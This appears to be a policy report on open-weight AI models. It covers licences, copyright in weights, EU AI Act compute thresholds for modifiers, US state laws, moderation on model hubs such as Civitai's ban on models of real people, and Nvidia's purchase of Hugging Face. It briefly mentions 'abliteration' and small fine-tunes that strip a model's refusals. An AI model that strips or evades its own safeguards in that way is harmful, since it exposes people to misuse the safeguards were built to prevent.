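Enforcement seems to be rare. No well-known court case has tested whether an open-weight licence can be enforced against a relabelled derivative, and suing a hobbyist would cost far more than it recovered. Pressure from users was enough to get Cursor to name its base model. Large companies have more reason to worry, since they have money to lose and their customers' lawyers may check the licences.

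Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* notes that some licences include an acceptable-use policy by linking to a web page that the developer can change. Someone who passes on those terms may not know what they will require next year.

### Can anyone own a set of weights?

How far a licence reaches depends partly on whether it is enforced as a contract or through copyright. A contract binds only people who agreed to it. Meta asks users to accept its terms before downloading Llama from its own page, but someone who downloads another person's copy may never see them. Copyright applies to everyone, including people who got their copy from someone else. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned code written by people rather than model weights, a US appeals court ruled that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright.

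It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. In the United States, copyright requires human authorship and some creativity, and hard work or expense isn't enough. Nobody chooses the individual weights, because a training program calculates them. The case for protection is that developers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and that copyright protects compiled software even though a program produces the final file. However, a compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, while training produces numbers that nobody wrote, which weakens the comparison. The answer may differ in other countries.

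If copyright doesn't cover weights, Meta might still have a contract claim against DeepSeek but would have a much weaker case against the invoice company. The first court to decide the question could rule either way, so it is risky to base a business plan on this uncertainty.

### When does the EU treat a modifier as a provider?

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version.

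The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the maker of a derivative becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model only if the modification significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

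Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of it is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The makers of SEA-LION trained the same model on another 200 billion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, or 1.3% of the original. They would have needed 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At the rate they paid, that would have cost about $3.8 million.

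| Modification | Share of the original computing | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 50 million tokens | 0.0003% | No |
| SEA-LION, with 200 billion tokens | 1.3% | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes |

The figure for Composer 2 assumes that about a quarter of the total computing went into the base model, as Cursor's vice president said. That puts Composer 2 at nine times the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025, but more to do so as companies spend more on them.

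The threshold can be much lower if the original developer doesn't disclose how much computing it used and the modifier can't estimate it. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it then falls to a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²². SEA-LION's training would have exceeded this, though a 50-million-token fine-tune would still be far below it. A modifier can therefore become a provider because the original developer didn't disclose its computing.

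A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the changes and the new training data. The duties are heavier if the base is a model "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The modifier then has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Composer 2 may be close to that level. The base model in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* repository uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2.5 had further training. Four times the K2 figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵. But the guidelines' passage on modifiers covers only bases that already count as systemic-risk models, so it's unclear how the Commission would treat this case.

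The amount of computing used is also a crude measure of how much a modification matters. Simple quantization and merging involve almost no training. The same is true of "abliteration", which can make a model much more dangerous by removing its refusals. The threshold in the guidelines is only indicative, which leaves room for exceptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold more firmly, as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

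### How far does the open-source exemption go?

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also don't need a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about the data or how the provider handles copyright. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

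The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public, and the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include bans on commercial use and requirements to get an extra licence above a certain number of users. The Llama licence therefore doesn't qualify, and Kimi K3's almost certainly doesn't either. GLM-5.3's probably doesn't qualify because, although the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses, Zhipu's review depends on a company's revenue rather than on what it does with the model.

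A provider can sell optional support or extra features without losing the exemption, but loses it if the model is available only through a paid service. Cursor couldn't use the exemption for Composer 2, because it never published the weights. A modifier can also lose the exemption if the base model has a restrictive licence, because the modifier can't release the whole derivative on freer terms than the base allows.

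A company can become a provider even without changing the model. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company puts the model into a product there, that company takes on the provider's duties.

### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

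The compute counted toward SB 53's threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The law is not entirely clear on whether a small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model becomes a developer of it. This matters little for most derivatives, since even Composer 2, by the estimate above, used only about an eighth of the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but lawmakers later rewrote the act along California's lines. Neither state requires the maker of an ordinary fine-tune to document the changes.

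### Should the duties stay with the original developer?

One argument for leaving duties with the developer of the base model is cost. That developer has a large budget, knows the training data and can test the model once for everyone. Someone who spends $22 on a fine-tune can't pay for a safety evaluation, and most derivatives have hardly any users. If each one needed full documentation, many hobbyists would stop publishing, while people who wanted to cause harm would ignore the rule. The Commission says it set a high threshold for a similar reason, so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden.

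The original developer can't know what others will do with the weights, and can't recall them. Only the modifier knows the new training data and the intended use. The Commission agrees that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will change the risk. The same is true of some small modifications, since a small amount of harmful training data can remove most of a model's refusals.

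The disagreement is partly about which risks the law should address. If the main danger is what a model is capable of, most of it comes from the base model, and the base model's developer should test for it. If the danger comes from removing safeguards or using the model for an unsuitable job, that developer's tests will miss it. The AI Act addresses some of these later risks through separate rules for finished AI systems, which apply to the company that puts a model into a product. Those rules do less about a modified model that someone only publishes for download.

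Requiring small makers to write a short statement of the base model, their changes and the new data is much easier to justify than requiring a full safety evaluation. The statement would take very little work, and nobody upstream can write it for them.

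## Who decides what a model hub carries?

Laws and licences limit what people may publish, but the company that runs a hub decides what the hub stores and shows. The company has a lot of influence over whether people find a model, but it can't make the model disappear, because anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere.

### What can a hub control?

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload a model without approval, but staff may remove it later if it breaks the site's rules.

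A hub can also let publishers restrict who downloads a model, which is called gating. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to log in, share contact details and accept a licence. The publisher can then approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta has done this with Llama. Gating gives the publisher a record of who accepted the terms, but it achieves little if another account offers an ungated copy.

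Ranking matters because nobody can look through three million models. Hugging Face's public list shows trending models first, and a place near the top attracts more visitors, which helps a model stay there. A publisher could lose much of its audience if the company changed the ranking formula, even if all the publisher's files stayed on the site.

Software defaults have a similar effect. If a programmer uses Hugging Face's Transformers library to classify the mood of a sentence without naming a model, the library downloads one that its maintainers chose. Many people never change the default.

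Finally, a hub sets storage limits and prices. Hugging Face stores public models free within broad limits but charges for larger amounts of private storage. In 2025 a free account came with 100 GB of private space, enough for only one 27-billion-weight model at 16 bits. This pricing encourages hobbyists to publish their experiments.

### How do other hubs differ?

| Hub | Owner | Who can add a model | Main source of income |
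|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Independent until Nvidia completes its purchase | Any account holder | Cloud services for companies |
| ModelScope | Alibaba | Any account holder | Supports Alibaba's cloud business |
| Ollama's library | Ollama | Staff choose the main list; users can upload under their own names | Paid cloud access to models |
| Civitai | Independent, with venture capital backing | Any account holder | Memberships and on-site currency |

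ModelScope is important mainly in China, where the government has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. It carries Alibaba's Qwen models and those of competitors, including DeepSeek. Ollama's main list is much shorter than the other hubs' catalogues. Users are less likely to find a model that isn't on the list, but they can still run it in Ollama if it is available as a GGUF file on Hugging Face.

Civitai specialises in image and video models, many of them adapters. Users can search by tags, look at sample pictures and spend a currency called Buzz to generate images on the site. Because Civitai sells Buzz and memberships to individuals, it depends on card payments, which gave payment companies power over what it could carry.

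### Models of real people on Civitai

Many of Civitai's adapters imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched. By the end of 2024 people were adding almost 2,400 a month, and the models had 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each.

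Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. In a separate sample of about 2,080 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

The count depends on uploaders' own tags, so it misses models without the tag, and a download doesn't show what someone made with the file. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer had explicit tags, but these percentages probably understate the intended sexual use because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

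Civitai's rule was also hard to enforce. The company allowed models of real people as long as nobody showed those people in a "mature or suggestive context". Staff could check the sample pictures on a model's page, but they couldn't see what users generated on their own computers after downloading the model.

Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's, prohibiting content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models on Hugging Face that appeared to break this rule, about 4% of those they examined there, compared with 18% on Civitai.

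Uploading was concentrated too. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts had uploaded only one. Tips for all these models came to about $1,500, or four cents per model, so payment companies had little leverage over the people who made them but much more over Civitai.

### How payment companies changed the rules

In spring 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments. It also stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

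404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor despite these concessions and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the change had to be complete that week. The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The deadline suggests that the need for payment partners determined the timing, even if the law would eventually have required Civitai to change its rules.

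The ban was broader than Civitai's old rule and easier to apply. Staff only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person, and no longer had to guess what someone intended to do with it. But the ban also ruled out harmless uses, such as satire or people making pictures of themselves.

### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. 404 Media (2025) reported in July that many had moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. By then Tensor.Art was also restricting models of celebrities and pornography, and it too blamed payment processors.

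Other users had organised an archive on Discord, a chat service, and copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is less than 15% of the number on Civitai, which had kept growing after the Oxford count. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that Hugging Face executives had publicly called for an end to deepfake pornography.

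The same pressure hadn't kept these models off Hugging Face. This may be partly because Hugging Face earns most of its money from companies, so a card processor has less power over it than over Civitai. Its corporate customers could apply pressure too, but they would first have to know about a few thousand files among millions.

The removal probably reduced casual use, because people could no longer search Civitai for these models by tag or generate pictures with them there, and had to know where the copies were. But the removal didn't destroy the files, and the archive shows how quickly volunteers can move thousands of them. Repeating the Oxford count across the sites that received the models would show how much use fell.

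Like payment companies, model developers can influence what a hub offers, even long after releasing the weights. In July 2025 Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, prohibited people from making sexually explicit content with its models. Civitai then removed Stability's core models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

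Moderation can also be inconsistent without any clear outside demand. In an older case, reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated Chinese leader Xi Jinping's singing voice, while similar models of Joe Biden remained. The reason may have been political favouritism, or it may have been that somebody complained about the Xi model and nobody complained about the Biden ones. Outsiders can't easily tell which unless a hub publishes its removals and the reasons for them.

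### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Calcalistech's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. Those investors include Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, which would profit from the sale though it could put them at a disadvantage.

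Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of about $150 million. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. More than 18 million people use the hub, so annual revenue is about $8 per user, though most users pay nothing. The company's main source of income is cloud services for companies, such as private versions of the hub and machines to run their models, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*.

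Nvidia can easily afford a hub that earns little, since the price is about twelve days of its revenue. An analyst quoted by Deutscher expects Nvidia to benefit from seeing which models, datasets and architectures are becoming popular, as this could help it design future chips. The hub might benefit too, since another analyst, quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), says it "likely needs deeper pockets to scale".

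Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder, that it would continue to support rival chips and clouds, and that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia's chips. This rules out refusing outright to support competitors, but his announcement doesn't mention search rankings, default settings or who may see data about rivals' customers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) goes further and reports that the hub wouldn't prioritise Nvidia's hardware.

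Hugging Face itself seems to have once considered Nvidia's influence a risk. It turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to protect its neutrality, according to Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*.

The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November didn't change that plan, according to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. On 4 December the deal still needed regulators' approval.

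### What are regulators asking?

Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Reuters cited two unnamed people (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department declined to comment.

By the next day, the US Justice Department had not publicly challenged Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face or issued a "second request", according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). A second request is a formal demand for documents, and the companies can't complete a merger until they have answered it and a waiting period has passed.

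The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also looking at its 2025 purchase of SchedMD, a maker of open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers, 华尔街见闻 reports. That purchase is a useful precedent because Nvidia promised to keep SchedMD's software open as well. Officials also want to know whether Nvidia has offered customers more of its scarce chips if they buy its other products. These questions concern the same kind of behaviour that critics fear at the hub, though an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

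Europe has an interest in the deal because Hugging Face's founders are French and half its staff work in Paris, according to Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026). However, the European Commission may have no automatic right to review it. EU merger rules normally require at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU sales, or €100 million under an alternative test. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €130 million, so more than three-quarters of it would have to come from the EU to meet even the lower threshold.

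A national regulator can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies use AI chips efficiently, and the Commission approved it without conditions in December 2024, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). MLex reports that Nvidia has challenged this type of referral in the EU's General Court. The ruling could affect how Europe handles Hugging Face.

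### How could an owner disadvantage rivals?

Economists use the word foreclosure for a situation in which a company that controls something its rivals need uses that control to weaken them. It can refuse them access, but it can also give them worse access. Hugging Face's owner would have three main ways to do this:

- **Ranking:** It could place Nvidia's Nemotron models above more popular ones from other developers.
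- **Defaults:** When a customer rents a machine through the hub, the page could select an Nvidia chip even if a cheaper AMD chip would do the job.
- **Technical support:** Hugging Face's engineers could make new models work on Nvidia's chips immediately and take weeks to do the same for AMD's.

None of these would break the promise that developers can choose their own hardware. Most would still choose whatever worked first.

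Regulators usually ask whether an owner could do this and whether it would profit. Nvidia's profit wouldn't depend much on the hub's revenue, because a 0.04% increase in Nvidia's own sales would bring in as much as Hugging Face's entire revenue. Nvidia could therefore lose all of the hub's customers and still make more money overall, whereas an independent Hugging Face would risk its whole business by favouring one chip maker.

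Nvidia has much less reason to hide other developers' models, because those models also help sell its chips. Rival chip makers therefore have more to fear from the purchase than rival model developers do, though a developer that designed a model mainly for AMD's or Huawei's chips could share their concern.

### Would users simply leave?

The first reply to these fears is that weights are easy to copy. A publisher can upload the same files to several hubs or let users download them directly from each other's computers, as Mistral did with Mixtral in 2023. Programs that normally download models from Hugging Face can often use a mirror if the user changes one setting, and many people in China already do this.

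Replacing the whole hub is harder. About 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads. If they averaged 20 GB, a copy of them all would take up 880 terabytes and cost around $18,000 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Delivering the files would cost far more. The hub had roughly 890 million language model downloads in September 2026. If each transferred 1 GB at a cost of one cent, these downloads alone would cost $8.9 million a month, compared with Hugging Face's monthly revenue of about $12.5 million. The true cost could be much lower, because many of these requests fetch only a small file. Even so, a free competitor would need a wealthy backer.

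The second reply is that a biased hub would lose users. Brussels Report, in an opinion piece that supports the deal, accepts that Hugging Face serves Europe's interests only if it remains neutral. Neutrality helped Hugging Face attract users, so Nvidia has a reason to preserve that neutrality. If developers left, Nvidia would lose the information about their choices that makes the hub valuable to it.

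Being able to leave a hub protects users best against changes they notice. When Civitai banned models of real people, everyone affected knew and could look for another site. Someone who sees slightly worse search results, or waits longer for AMD support, may never know that the hub's owner caused it. A publisher that leaves also loses its followers, links and place in the rankings, so it may stay even if it notices a change.

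### What evidence would settle the question?

Outsiders could measure several things before and after the sale:

| Measurement | Sign of foreclosure | Sign that users keep the owner in check |
|---|---|---|
| Search position compared with use on other sites | Nvidia's models rise without gaining users elsewhere | Positions continue to follow use |
| Time until new models work on rival chips | It gets longer | It stays the same or gets shorter |
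| Hardware selected by default | Nvidia's chip, even when a cheaper one would do | The choice depends on price and suitability |
| Downloads from other hubs after a biased change | They barely move | They rise, and the owner reverses the change |

The second measurement needs particular care because Nvidia could improve support for its own chips without harming anyone. Suppose new models now take two days to work on Nvidia's chips and ten on AMD's. If Nvidia's delay fell to one day, customers would be better off and AMD's service would be unchanged. If AMD's delay instead rose to twenty-five days, AMD would have a much stronger complaint, unless its own engineers had caused the delay.

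Researchers can record search results, default settings and support times now, while Hugging Face is still independent. Without those records, it will be difficult to show later that the new owner changed anything.

Governments may overrule even a neutral owner. In its filing on the purchase, Nvidia lists changing AI regulation among the risks, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. If the United States ordered American hubs to remove Chinese models, Hugging Face could have to take down Qwen and perhaps its more than 170,000 known derivatives. ModelScope would probably still carry the originals, but many of the derivatives exist only where their makers uploaded them.
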